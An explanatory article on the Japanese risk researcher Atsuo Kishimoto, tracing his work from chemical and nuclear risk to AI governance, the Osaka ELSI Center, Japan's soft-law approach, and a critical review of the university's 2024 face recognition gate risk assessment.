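# Atsuo Kishimoto on risk-based AI regulation, soft law and Japan's approach

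## Kishimoto's work on risk before AI, 1998–2020

Atsuo Kishimoto (born 1970) is a Japanese risk researcher at Osaka University. He argues that organisations should assess the risks of a new technology themselves before using it, because law lags behind technology and obeying it is not enough. This matters in Japan because the government relies mostly on non-binding guidance for artificial intelligence (AI), which leaves many precautions to the organisations that build and use the systems. Before working on AI, Kishimoto took a doctorate in economics at Kyoto University in 1998 and worked until 2014 at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research institute. His field there was risk assessment and the economic analysis of environmental, safety and health rules, according to CiDER's *Researchers*, a staff page of Osaka University's infectious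 disease centre. He moved to the University of Tokyo in 2014 and to Osaka in 2017.

In an interview with the ELSI Center (2021), Kishimoto recalls that he first worked on chemicals and nanomaterials, turned to radiation and natural disasters after the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and took up AI only after that. The centre is an Osaka University unit founded in 2020, and ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues, the non-technical problems that arise when people put a new technology to use. NII's *Kishimoto Atsuo 岸本 充生*, an entry in the national database of research grants, lists him in 2026 as a professor at both the ELSI Center and the D3 Center, the university's data science institute. Kishimoto (2024), in *社会技術共創研究センターのご紹介と趣旨説明*, a slide deck introducing the ELSI Center, lists himself as its director since 2020. The 2026 entry does not mention the directorship,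 so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

### Hazard, likelihood and severity

In risk research, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, while a risk combines the chance of harm with its severity. A volcano on an uninhabited island is a hazard, but it poses little risk until people settle there. In *科学技術イノベーションとエマージングリスク*, a lecture on emerging risks, Kishimoto (2020) describes risk as a function of hazard, exposure (such as how many people live in the affected area) and vulnerability (how likely a given force is to make something fail). Natural hazards recur at irregular intervals while the society around them keeps changing, so the risk is always partly new. His example is the 2011 disaster, when a tsunami struck a nuclear plant, petrochemical complexes and a population dependent on cars. Many of these combinations had no precedent.

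Likelihood and severity are easy to confuse. In *新しい医療のリスクとベネフィットの考え方*, a talk for patients and the public on new medical treatments, Kishimoto (2021) asks the audience which of six misfortunes they would most like to abolish for the rest of their lives: a meteorite strike, a shark attack, a random street attack, a mosquito bite, norovirus or lightning. Someone who thinks only of severity picks the meteorite, while someone who also considers likelihood may well pick the mosquito. Kishimoto says that putting the two on separate axes turns a yes-or-no question about danger into a matter of degree, and lets people compare one risk with another or with its own past level.

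In a hypothetical example, fault A in an online service hits 1 user in 1,000 each year and costs each victim 10,000 yen, while fault B hits 1 user in 100,000 and costs each victim 1,000,000 yen. Likelihood times severity is 10 yen per user per year for both. A safeguard that halves the likelihood of fault B is worth 5 yen per user per year, so it passes a cost-benefit test at a price of 3 yen and fails at 8. If the operator buys it, the remaining 5 yen of risk from fault B is the residual risk.

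People may not regard faults A and B as equally bad. In *原発差止めとリスク認知の関係*, slides for a workshop on lawsuits to stop nuclear plants, Kishimoto (2018) contrasts two schools of thought, both represented by influential papers from 1979. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson wanted risks measured and compared so that society would reduce the largest first. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that lay people also respond to dread and unfamiliarity, and held that their judgements contain wisdom as well as error. Kishimoto thinks calculation should come first, supplemented by qualities such as dread.

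Two court rulings illustrate why Kishimoto does not want public feeling to lead decisions about risk. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court ruled against the Ikata nuclear plant because nobody could show that the chance of an eruption of the Aso volcano reaching it was small enough. In September 2018 the same court still could not rule out such an eruption, but it decided in the plant's favour, partly because most of the public did not seem to worry about catastrophic eruptions. Kishimoto observes that public perception of risk had helped residents claim compensation after Fukushima and now helped a power company. He compares the ruling to a win by default, because in his view the company had done nothing to earn the result.

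### What counts as acceptable

Kishimoto's definition of safety comes from an international guide for writers of standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51: "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Showing that something is safe then takes several steps, which the 2018 slides put in order:

1. Decide what to protect.
2. Estimate how large the risk to it is (risk assessment).
3. Set the level above which the risk is intolerable, taking account of benefits, costs, side effects on other risks, fairness and ethics.
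4. Keep the risk below that level (risk management), and prepare for failure with crisis plans, accident investigation, insurance and compensation.
5. Explain the whole chain to the public, with evidence (risk communication).

Science can do most of the second step but not the third, and much of Kishimoto's work before AI concerns officials who write as if it could do the third. In *科学と政策の間をつなぐために*, a talk on food, sea walls and nuclear safety, Kishimoto (2020) uses the pesticide chlorpyrifos as an example. In one experiment, rats ate 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily for two years. Harm appeared at 1 milligram, so 0.1 was the highest dose without observed harm. Regulators divide that by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because sensitivity varies among people. The result, 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, is the acceptable daily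 intake, and both factors of 10 are conventions. Kishimoto adds that the usual Japanese name for the 0.1 figure, literally "non-toxic amount", is close to a mistranslation, because the experimenters only failed to observe harm at that dose.

That method does not work for carcinogens with no known safe dose. In 1996 a Japanese government council chose a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 as its provisional target for air pollutants, and regulators later applied the same figure to drinking water. Regulators ban food additives of this kind, but for mould toxins they aim to keep levels as low as reasonably achievable. The treatment depends on whether somebody added the substance on purpose and how hard it is to avoid, which are policy grounds rather than biological ones.

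Sea walls are a starker example of the same point. In 2013 the governor of Miyagi, a prefecture devastated by the 2011 tsunami, told reporters that the planned heights had a proper scientific basis. For one stretch of coast, planners had simulated a tsunami of a size that occurs once every several decades to a few centuries, obtained a water level of 8.9 metres and added a metre for safety. Under the guidelines, the coastal authority was then supposed to weigh scenery, cost, upkeep and public use before fixing the final height. Kishimoto found that the final height was simply the calculated 9.9 metres. The authority had skipped the weighing and credited science with the answer. He advises against both pretending that science decides everything and falling back on "we don't know" or political will, and recommends explaining what lies between these extremes.

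In *規制の政策評価のこれまでとこれから*, a training lecture for officials, Kishimoto (2021) defines regulatory impact analysis as predicting the effects of several options, including ones without regulation, and showing persuasively that the benefits of the chosen option justify its costs. His example is the 2014 American rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. Analysts multiplied the share of accidents that a device could prevent by how well it works and by how well drivers notice and react. A camera with a 180-degree view would save the equivalent of 30.1 lives. The benefits came to $396.0 million against installation costs of $556.7 million, a net loss of $160.7 million. The government still concluded that the benefits justified the costs, in part because many of the victims are children. The analysis lets people who disagree with that decision see exactly what they are disputing.

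Japan has required such analysis since 2007, but only for laws and cabinet orders. When a ministry lowered the weight threshold for regulating drones from 200 to 100 grams, it did not have to do the analysis because it made the change by ordinance. Ministries also tend to write the analysis after they have settled the rule, so they have little reason to quantify anything or compare alternatives. Kishimoto describes the Japanese system as valuable but going to waste.

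### Rules that follow accidents

Kishimoto argues for looking ahead because safety rules tend to be made in reaction to incidents. In *Atsuo Kishimoto*, a faculty profile from the Tokyo years, Kishimoto writes that almost all existing safety measures and regulations were hasty reactions to some adverse event, and that such reactions tend to be excessive or unnecessary and can end the development of a new technology. The profile gives no figures to support this sweeping claim. In the ELSI Center interview, Kishimoto makes the milder claim that even a very rare incident usually brings new rules, while foreseeable problems often get no response until they happen. Developers may even avoid studying safety, because critics take the study itself as a sign that the technology is dangerous.

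In his 2020 lecture on emerging risks, Kishimoto explains why regulation tends to follow disasters. People focus on recent events and neglect distant or statistical risks, so money and rules go towards preventing the last disaster. Regulators who investigate a risk that later materialises face the accusation that they knew and did nothing. Japanese lawmakers also look for "legislative facts", the actual social or economic conditions that justify a statute, and there may be too few of these before an accident. Kishimoto's example is the aviation law, which the government amended for drones only after an incident. Successful prevention also goes unnoticed. He wants a permanent cycle in which public bodies search for new risks, rank them, and record a decision on whether to act. *Visualization and Bridging the Gap Between Science and Policy* (Kishimoto, 2021), an article prompted by the coronavirus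 pandemic, adds that governments must develop such methods in normal times, or they will be unable to use them in an emergency.

Kishimoto also wrote on nuclear regulation for an international readership. *Public Attitudes and Institutional Changes in Japan following Nuclear Accidents* (2017) draws on sources ranging from government opinion surveys of the late 1960s to the Fukushima inquiries of 2012. It is one of ten case studies in a book on how governments respond to crises. In *Policy Shock*, the editors, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), describe responses from cosmetic gestures to reorganised institutions and tighter standards. This finding covers the whole book and is not necessarily Kishimoto's verdict on Japan. The book also offers only limited support for his broader claim. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that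 they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis. Such cases can show how a shock changes rules, but not what share of all rules began with a shock or how often a shock changes nothing.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

A risk-based approach applies stricter rules or precautions where the risk is higher. The rules may be hard law, which is legally binding and usually carries penalties, or soft law, which consists of guidelines and standards that aim to shape conduct but are not legally binding.

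People use "risk-based" for two different activities. A legislator can sort uses of a technology into categories and attach duties to each, as the EU AI Act does, judging whole classes of use in advance without seeing any particular product. An organisation can also assess its own system in the place where it will run, and fit its precautions to what it finds. The two assessments can give different results. A face recognition gate might fall into a legal category with light duties and still cause serious trouble at one entrance, because of who passes through it and what happens to those it rejects. Both activities can occur under hard or soft law, since a statute can oblige companies to assess themselves and a voluntary guideline can contain a table of categories.

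Before his work on AI, Kishimoto gave a lecture on impact analysis that recommended proportionality, meaning that officials should analyse a rule in more depth the more it is likely to affect society. Canada, for example, expects officials to state a rule's benefits and costs in money terms when compliance would cost more than 10 million Canadian dollars, and asks for less analysis below that. This approach sorts regulations by their impact rather than technologies by their danger.

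The nuclear slides are closer to the second meaning. In them, Kishimoto puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes the technology. The promoter should supply the risk assessment and the cost-benefit analysis and, where no tolerable level of risk has been set, propose one. Two conditions separate this kind of self-assessment from a company simply declaring itself safe. A third-party body must check the work, and society must agree on the line between tolerable and intolerable risk.

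An organisation may protect itself first when it manages risk, and Kishimoto's own account of hospitals supports this concern. In the 2021 medical talk, he says that medical safety began as risk management to protect the hospital's legal and financial position, an aim that could conflict with patient safety. The two aims came together only as hospitals learned that better care, by preventing accidents, was also their own best protection. A company whose mistakes harm strangers may never learn the same lesson, so an outsider would most want to check the first step on Kishimoto's list, deciding what to protect.

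In a profile for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, Kishimoto uses the English phrase "risk based approach" and calls the approach important. The profile is undated but cites a December 2022 broadcast, so it is later than the work described so far. He says he wants to draw on experience from other fields to establish risk assessment, management and communication in advance. He is discussing genome synthesis and the use of data in research, where the border between medical and non-medical work is blurring and ethical review has large gaps. The profile does not discuss AI law and is not evidence that he supports risk categories in legislation.

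## Why obeying the law is not enough: the argument of 2020–2023

Kishimoto's earlier subjects, such as pesticides, sea walls and nuclear plants, had regulators and written standards that he could criticise. When he became head of the ELSI Center in April 2020, many new uses of personal data and AI had no standard that fitted them. There he developed an argument about how an organisation should decide what to do when no standard fits, building on a thirty-year-old idea from genetics.

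### ELSI from the genome to AI

The Human Genome Project was an American government programme to read all of human DNA, at a cost of about $3 billion. The biologist James Watson took charge of it on 1 October 1988. He told reporters that 3% of its research money should go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), according to webあかし's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an essay on digital technology and constitutional values. A government working group took on predicting these implications, encouraging public debate and drafting policies. It published its first report in January 1990, as the medical weekly 週刊医学界新聞 (2023) recounts, and the ELSI research programme started the same year.

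The best-known fear was that employers and insurers would discriminate against people because of their genes. In *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称ELSIセンター）の目指していること*, a talk introducing the Osaka centre, Kishimoto (2022) credits the programme with helping to bring about an American law against such discrimination. A later law raised the programme's share of the research budget to at least 5%, and spending peaked at about 2.7 billion yen a year around 2010. Other American programmes copied the arrangement for nanotechnology and brain science, while Europeans developed it into "responsible research and innovation". Japan had almost no dedicated funding, and scholars there mostly contributed by sitting on committees alongside their main work.

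The Osaka centre extended ELSI to every new technology. Kishimoto expects life scientists to ask why anyone would revive such a much-used term. He gives two reasons in *人文社会科学の知見を活かしたELSI共創研究*, a summary of the centre's research. Data businesses and AI have provoked a series of public backlashes, and innovation is getting faster.

On 30 April 2020, within a month of the centre's opening, Kishimoto and his colleague Kudo issued a draft of ten points on smartphone apps that trace contacts with COVID-19 patients. Slides from the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine (JSRM, 2020) cite the draft and use Japan's app to show why people should examine both a technology and the whole system around it.

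### Ethics, law and society

Kishimoto also treats the ethical, legal and social parts of ELSI separately, whereas Japanese life scientists had often used the term as a synonym for bioethics. The table is based on his 2022 talk and his January 2023 slides, *ELSIセンター 概要説明・これまでの歩み*.

| | Meaning | How it changes | What an organisation can do about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Norms people ought to rely on, ideally the basis of law | Stable in the short term, can shift over the longer term | Adopt principles, use checklists, assess risks |
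| Law | The rules in force | Follows technology late | Present evidence for reform, lobby, help write standards |
| Society | Something like public opinion | Quickly and unpredictably | Show the benefits, let people take part, explain the ethical work |

Kishimoto argues that technology changes faster than legislators revise the law, which is known as the pacing problem, so a company that looks only to the law may find nothing useful there. He considers public opinion about new things too unstable to plan by. In his view, ethics is the steadiest of the three in the short term, so it matters more as law and public opinion become less reliable. He calls ethics a compass but adds that it is not an eternal truth.

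A project can go wrong under this scheme in two ways. It may be lawful but still provoke a backlash because it falls short ethically or socially, or it may involve a technology that legislators never imagined, as with drones, self-driving cars, Uber and renting private homes to tourists. Kishimoto says that Japanese companies used to drop an idea once they learned that the law did not allow it. He wants them to ask whether society could accept the idea and, if so, to lobby for a change in the law. He also wants them to propose ethical norms where none exist. His position can therefore lead a company to challenge the law as well as to be more cautious than the law requires.

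*社会技術としてのELSI対応* (Kishimoto, 2025), a later slide deck, uses the same model to distinguish what is technically possible from what is socially permissible. Anyone with a large enough dataset can now train a model that predicts or classifies people, or at least appears to. A use is permissible only if it brings some benefit and poses a small enough risk to society and to the people who supplied the data. Companies have traditionally judged this by asking the legal department about court rulings and the public relations department about public opinion, and few have anyone responsible for ethics.

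Japan's privacy law shows why the legal department can no longer settle the matter alone. Kishimoto describes the older law as a set of formal rules, so an outsider could easily see whether a company had followed them. A 2020 amendment forbids using personal information in ways that risk encouraging "unlawful or unjust" acts, and deciding what is "unjust" takes judgement. Courts normally decide this case by case, which takes years. Kishimoto concludes that a company must assess the risks of its product before launch, take countermeasures and then show that no ethically unacceptable risk remains. On this reading, companies assess themselves partly to obey the law, because the law has become less specific.

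The argument is weakest in assuming that ethics is stable. In Kishimoto's own example, same-sex marriage, the civil code can change only after ethical norms do, and those norms change only after society accepts such marriages. Ethics then looks like public opinion that has had time to settle, and opinion about a technology launched last year has not. A principle that a company has just proposed may be wise, but it is too new to be called a stable norm.

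### The cameras at Osaka station

Kishimoto's standard example of a lawful project that failed dates from 2014. He told Kiichiro Inui, a researcher at the education institute of the company Recruit, that the organisers planned to install some 90 cameras in the Osaka station building and record people's routes through it (Inui, 2023). They announced that this would cause no trouble because they would not identify anyone. After press reports, people feared that the cameras would track them personally, and the organisers called off the experiment. A review committee of outside lawyers and others later found no legal problem, but judged the explanation and publicity grossly inadequate.

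The organisers and the public could both have been right about the facts, because a system can record a person's route without learning their name. It must still recognise the same person from one camera to the next. The assurance that nobody would be identified answered a legal question about identity but did not address passers-by's worry about being followed.

The case is good evidence that legality does not guarantee acceptance, but weaker evidence that ethics would have served as a compass. The committee criticised communication, which Kishimoto's own scheme places under society rather than ethics, and his account of the finding does not show whether clearer notices would have satisfied people. An ethical review might have examined a harder question, such as whether a commuter who objected had any practical way to avoid the cameras.

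Kishimoto pairs this case with the opposite failure. In the January 2023 slides, a manager hears of a new project and asks, "What if something happens?" The manager recalls past scandals, wants to know what the ministries and competitors think, and suspends the company's research until the answer is clear. Someone hears that an international body is discussing safety and collects its papers. The company ends up unable to do anything new. Kishimoto attributes both failures to a lack of "social technology", his term for the know-how to bridge the gap between a technology and society. Assessing the risk gives the nervous manager a basis for a decision and prompts the overconfident one to pause and check for problems.

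### The pacing problem and agile governance

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the centre a fast-moving case to study. In *生成AI（Generative AI）の倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ELSI）論点の概観*, Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) surveyed the issues critics had raised up to March 2023, including copyright, bias, privacy, false information and the low pay of workers who labelled harmful text. They warned that the picture might look quite different within a week or a month. In September, Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide (2023) followed with a second survey, *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI*, which concentrated on policy around the world.

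The first survey includes a clear example of law and ethics diverging. Since 2018, Japanese copyright law has had an exception for "information analysis", which legislators wrote with machine learning in mind. Many critics still considered it unethical to let an image generator imitate living artists, whether or not copyright law allowed it.

Another case in the same survey counts against a strong version of the pacing problem. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there. It used the EU's general data protection law, which predates ChatGPT. Regulators can act quickly on a new product if the existing law is broad enough. The pacing problem is worse for detailed rules written for a particular technology.

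Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) built a policy on this difference. In METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), an expert group argues that laws lagging behind innovation miss new risks and obstruct useful products. The group favours laws that set goals, with non-binding guidelines on how to reach them. Companies, officials and others would write these guidelines together and revise them often. METI's *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021) sets out the full model, called agile governance, and METI (2022) is a guide to putting it into practice.

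The model is a cycle in which an organisation analyses its surroundings and the risks, sets goals, designs and runs its system, evaluates the results, makes improvements and starts again. For example, a delivery company using pavement robots might aim to injure nobody, discover that blind pedestrians trip over parked robots, and change where the robots wait without needing a new statute. The organisation can also revise its goals, partly because they conflict. For instance, making a system more transparent usually increases the risk to privacy if the system handles private data.

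Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, is one of the model's academic proponents and sat on the ministry's study group, according to METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021). In his slide deck *アジャイル・ガバナンス* (2024), he uses the example of the road traffic law, under which a driver turning right at a junction must not obstruct oncoming vehicles. If making another car slow down counts as obstruction, a self-driving car can hardly ever turn right. Inatani wants the companies that build and run such systems to balance benefits and risks themselves, quickly and continually.

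Inatani proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Under ordinary negligence law, courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm. The developer of a learning system knows that it will sometimes fail but not how, so courts could find negligence in every case or in none. Strict liability doesn't rely on the company's goodwill, because it gives the company a financial reason to spend on prevention until a further precaution would cost more than the harm it avoids. If even a proper search could not have revealed the risk, the company would first compensate the victim and then recover the money by proving this.

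The legal scholar Hiroki Habuka also defends the approach. In *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, he interprets Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 as setting up the same kind of cycle, in which the government plans, acts, investigates cases of harm and revises its measures.

Kishimoto appears to have taken no public position on agile governance as a policy. His 2025 slides describe the centre's research style as "agile", next to the launch date of ChatGPT, but this refers to how the researchers work and is not an endorsement of METI's model. He and the ministry's experts agree that law lags behind technology, but it is not known whether he would accept Inatani's remedy.

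### Is ethics too vague to decide anything?

An ELSI researcher observes in a Tokyo University of Science magazine that hardly anyone denies that companies should consider the ethical, legal and social issues of their products. Deciding what to do about a particular product is harder. A sceptic can add that companies already check for legality, run user tests and undergo various reviews, and that after an accident they can only explain, compensate and tighten those checks.

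The centre's own work with companies illustrates the difficulty. In 2020 it held ten meetings with Osaka's metro operator and the advertising company Dentsu. The operator then adopted five principles for personal data: obey the law and respect human rights, value customers' wishes, manage data strictly, be transparent, and keep reviewing and improving. These principles are so general that both supporters and opponents of the station cameras could have cited all five.

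Kishimoto proposes attaching ethics to procedures. *研究倫理審査をRRIの中核に位置づける* (Kishimoto 2023), a slide deck on research ethics review, takes medicine as the model. A new drug passes an ethics review before research on people begins, then goes through clinical trials, official approval and monitoring after sale. Most other fields have only some of these steps. A technology company may have a legal department, a quality department and a recall procedure but no review of its early research, while local governments adopting new technology have no safeguards. Kishimoto wants to extend ethics review to non-medical work and to the whole life of a technology. Some companies have set up review systems for their research, including the online marketplace Mercari in 2021 and the internet company CyberAgent in 2022.

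Procedures do not remove the vagueness. According to Kishimoto's slides, reviewers outside medicine often have no guidelines or training, and standards differ so much between universities and departments that researchers could go "ethics review shopping" for a lenient committee. Still, a review requires named people to give reasons before launch, which could have helped the organisers of the station experiment. It can also be detailed, as when Osaka University scored 13 separate risks of its own face recognition gates. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because the law leaves similar gaps. Somebody has to decide what counts as an "unjust" use of data, just as regulators had to choose a margin of safety for pesticides.

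### Can ELSI work become a way to avoid responsibility?

According to the November 2026 essay in webあかし, ELSI has come to mean every non-technical issue, and unless researchers make clear what the ethical, legal and social perspectives are each for, their work may be little more than a way of escaping responsibility for a technology's effects. Similarly, a company can commission an ethical study, publish its principles and carry on as before. Kishimoto's separation of the three perspectives makes their purposes clear by assigning each one a role and its own remedies.

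The larger worry is that scholars may lose their independence, and Kishimoto concedes much of this. In his 2022 talk he reports the American complaint of "ELSIfication", that scholars who should criticise science grew too close to the scientists who paid them. A philosopher employed on a large engineering project will find it hard to say that the project should stop. Kishimoto considers conflicts of interest inherent in the field and says researchers must keep them constantly in mind. To colleagues who fear becoming servants of the sciences, he replies that nobody listens to scholars who seem useless, so he plays the servant to get inside a project and influence its direction.

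He also told Inui that the centre does joint research rather than consultancy and publishes what it learns. Publication helps because outsiders can criticise the work. But being aware of a conflict of interest does not remove it, and the centre benefits from good relations with its partners. By March 2025 it had carried out ten projects with nine companies and was preparing to open a joint laboratory with Mercari. In his 2018 nuclear slides, Kishimoto wanted a third party to check the promoter's risk assessment. Such a check is a stronger safeguard than a researcher's vigilance, provided the third party does not depend on the promoter for its next project.

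The essay in webあかし goes further and suggests that the law might require ELSI research for certain projects. Legislators would have to decide which projects endanger basic rights, or risk irreversible or uncertain harm, seriously enough to need it. They would also have to decide who pays, how the researchers stay independent, and whether an unfavourable finding leads to a comment in a report, a change of plan or a halt.

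## A risk assessment in practice: face recognition at Osaka University, 2024

New drugs go through checks from research to sale and afterwards, and ethics review is spreading to research outside medicine. In slides from March 2025, Kishimoto suggests that a university's own teaching and administration may have the fewest safeguards. A researcher who wants to study people may have to satisfy an ethics committee, but no committee is responsible for examining an AI system that the same university buys for its offices or classrooms.

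At a symposium of the Science Council of Japan that month, Kishimoto gave examples from education, such as software that flags students likely to drop out or families where a child may be suffering abuse. Schools often ask for consent as a precaution. This works when parents can picture the result, as with a sports-day photograph on the school website, but it works badly when software combines several kinds of data to infer something new, because few people can foresee what they are agreeing to. Kishimoto therefore asks schools, like companies, to show in advance that what they plan to do is safe, and suggests that local education boards set up something like a research ethics committee.

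In December 2023, Kishimoto's own university announced face recognition entry at 26 places on campus from April 2024, in a joint press release with the supplier, the large Japanese technology company NEC (Osaka University and NEC, 2023, *大阪大学と NEC、学生・教職員・卒業生などの統合 ID 基盤を構築*). The university has about 30,000 students and staff, and its buildings used a mix of metal keys and cards, with handwritten ledgers for key loans. The new system could update people's access automatically when they joined, moved or left.

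Kishimoto recalled at a workshop in Hiroshima that the ELSI Center learned of the plan from that press release and then contacted the office in charge of the university's digital projects. But in the published assessment, *大阪大学における全学DX推進施策のリスクアセスメント*, number 43 in the centre's ELSI NOTE series, Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) write that the office asked them to do the work. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the centre became involved after the university had chosen and announced the technology, so it was better placed to influence how the gates worked than whether the university installed them. About ten people carried out the assessment between January and March 2024, and the trial began in June at 27 sites.

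### From 57 worries to 13 risks

The method came out of a joint project that the centre and NEC had begun in July 2022. Kishimoto and colleagues started with three services that NEC was trying out in the resort town of Shirahama: an airport screen that greeted registered visitors, a camera that scored smiles, and payment by face with personalised coupons. In workshops with lawyers and other outsiders, they imagined people who would and would not use each service, and asked how it might affect them. The result was a guide with ten questions, divided into 36 detailed points. The questions include whether a service needs face recognition at all, whether it collects only the data it needs, and whether a mistake would seriously disadvantage anyone.

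Few of these questions have a simple yes or no answer, so the team restated them as risks, which an organisation can reduce by degrees. The team finished a prototype of the assessment method in December 2023.

The assessors first asked whether the gates needed a full assessment, since assessments take time and money. They decided that the gates did, because the system was new to the university, used fairly sensitive data and would operate where many outsiders come and go. They then traced how the system handles data. A user agrees to a privacy policy and uploads a photograph, which the university keeps on its own server and in NEC's cloud. At the door, software compares measurements of the face in front of the camera with those from the stored photograph, and unlocks the door if the match is close enough. The system deletes the pictures taken at the door after about two weeks. Use is voluntary,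 and people can keep their card keys.

The assessors also listed everyone the gates might affect, including students, staff, children at the campus nursery, canteen workers, contractors, neighbours, applicants and hospital patients. These people might want to protect things ranging from health and property to privacy, dignity, freedom, time and friendships.

Each assessor listed possible harms, noting who would suffer them and what they would lose. The group merged the resulting 57 entries into 13 risks. The table gives the number of entries behind each risk and the countermeasures the group matched to it. The published figures add up to 58, so one entry may appear twice.

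| Risk | Entries | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or keeping too much data | 1 | Keep entry logs for the shortest possible time |
| Introducing the system without consulting or informing people | 1 | Briefings, website, dialogue beforehand, enquiry desk |
| Fears and misunderstandings after poor explanation | 21 | Briefings, privacy policy, notices by the cameras |
| Unclear policy on giving data to public authorities | 2 | Briefings, privacy policy |
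| Difficulty in registering, changing or deleting a photograph | 3 | User manual |
| Weak justification when the system starts, changes or ends | 6 | Briefings, enquiry desk |
| False matches and false rejections | 8 | Notices by the cameras, card key as a fallback |
| Disadvantage to people who cannot or will not use it | 6 | English versions of key documents, card key as an alternative |
| Impersonation | 3 | Identity check at registration, card key as a fallback |
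| Nuisance behaviour, such as pulling faces at the camera | 2 | None listed |
| No check on the system after launch | 3 | Enquiry desk |
| Bystanders caught on camera | 1 | None listed |
| Invalid consent | 1 | Briefings, ban on using sign-up or usage rates as departmental targets |

### Scoring the risks

The group scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both impact and likelihood, then multiplied the two scores. The university had to act on risks that scored 8 or more, was to act if possible on those that scored 3 to 6, and could leave those that scored 1 or 2 alone. For harm to privacy and human rights, the impact levels were slight discomfort, temporary harm, harm needing treatment and irreversible harm. The likelihood levels were under 1% of people, at least 1%, at least 10% and at least 50%. For each risk, the assessors discussed the worst case they could reasonably imagine and agreed on a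 score.

Before countermeasures, four risks fell into the "must act" band, eight into "act if possible" and one into "optional". The group then scored all 13 again, assuming the university would carry out every countermeasure, and none remained in the "must act" band.

Invalid consent was among the risks that scored high at first. Staff in an office keen on the system might sign up because their colleagues had. In an invented example, if 20% of staff felt such pressure and the worst cases needed treatment, the score would be 3 × 3 = 9, and the university would have to act. If countermeasures cut the share to 5%, the score would fall to 3 × 2 = 6, which still calls for action if possible. Kishimoto and colleagues credit the briefings with a large reduction in this risk. The ban on targets looks like the stronger measure, because it removes a manager's reason to press people. Employees who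 learn at a briefing that they are free to refuse will find it no easier to do so in front of the boss.

A false match can mean that the system rejects a registered user, who then misses a meeting or a class, or that it admits a stranger. According to the assessment, notices and the card key reduce this risk. A card helps a user who is locked out but doesn't prevent the system from admitting a stranger, and a single score for both failures hides this difference.

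The card also protects people who cannot or will not use face recognition, including visually impaired people and those who want to opt out for a while. English versions of important documents help people who do not read Japanese. When scoring the risks, the assessors had already assumed that everyone could go on using a card, so they may have counted its benefit twice by also listing it as a countermeasure. Keeping the cards also conflicts with one purpose of the project, to reduce the work of managing keys and cards. If the university withdraws the cards, several of the scores will no longer hold.

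The harm feared from excessive data collection was a leak of information that the university had no need to keep. Storing entry logs for a shorter time reduces the amount that can leak, but not the likelihood of a leak. The group left cybersecurity out of the assessment because the university was handling it separately. That division of labour is sensible, but it means the 13 scores do not measure how safe the stored photographs are.

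All 13 risks remained to some degree. Nuisance behaviour and the filming of bystanders had no countermeasure, so their scores presumably did not change. The only measure for the lack of checks after launch was an enquiry desk, which misses people who stop using the gates without complaining. Kishimoto and colleagues concluded that, broadly, the system probably posed no unacceptable risk. They added that they could not be sure they had found every risk, that some people are more sensitive than others, and that an assessment after launch was essential.

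### What the scores can and cannot support

Multiplying impact by likelihood makes sense when both are real quantities, as in the earlier example of faults with a cost in yen per user. Here the numbers are only ranks. Irreversible harm has rank 4 and slight discomfort has rank 1, but this does not mean that the first is four times as bad.

In a system with 30,000 users, irreversible psychological harm to 290 people, just under 1%, scores 4 × 1 = 4. Slight discomfort for 15,000 people also scores 4 (1 × 4), and the method requires action on neither. If ten more people suffered irreversible harm, that harm's score would double to 8 and action would become compulsory. But a harm that affects 3,000 people has the same likelihood rank as one that affects 14,000.

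Scores also depend on what the assessors count. They suggested measuring privacy harms by the share of people affected, but lost time by the share of uses. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 1% of attempts and a typical user passes through it 800 times a year. With the same cut-offs, the likelihood rank is 2 if one counts uses but 4 if one counts people, because almost every user would be wrongly rejected at least once in the year. Both calculations are correct, but they could put the same fault in different bands.

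These flaws matter less at Osaka than they might elsewhere, because most of the countermeasures were cheap and the university loses little by putting up an unnecessary notice. The ranking matters more when a precaution is expensive and managers use a score of 6 as a reason not to pay for it. Requiring action on any irreversible harm, however few people it affects, would partly fix the problem.

Because the assessment was published, readers can also see problems in its categories. The largest, with 21 entries, lists fear of surveillance as a result of poor explanation, alongside the mistaken belief that face recognition was compulsory. This implies that the remedy is to explain more. But the December 2023 press release named possible later uses, including recording attendance at lectures and logging on to office computers, so a student who worried that the gates might lead to monitoring had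 not necessarily misunderstood anything. The assessment covered entry only, and Kishimoto and colleagues recommended a separate check for each later use. Small extensions could each pass such a check even if students would have rejected the full set of uses at the start.

A reader can make this objection only because the centre published its categories and countermeasures. The repository record for the assessment by Kishimoto and colleagues had 1,851 accesses by 29 August 2025, so people did consult it. The scores are harder to check because the assessors did not give their reasons for each one.

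### Who did the assessing

The assessors described their position as similar to that of a third party. They were separate from the office running the project, which gave them some distance, but they belonged to the university installing the system. This is a weaker arrangement than the outside check Kishimoto wanted for nuclear plants in 2018, especially because the same group chose the risks, the scale and the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

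The assessment also had a tie to the supplier, as its second author, Takanori Tanaka, was an NEC employee on secondment to the centre. The first page discloses this and states that he took part on behalf of the centre and had no direct connection with the NEC department supplying Osaka. NEC had also helped to develop the method. None of this shows that the scores were biased, and four "must act" ratings are not a favourable result for a partner's product. But disclosure only alerts readers to possible bias and doesn't test the scores. An assessor with no stake in the university or NEC could have tested them by scoring the same 13 risks independently.

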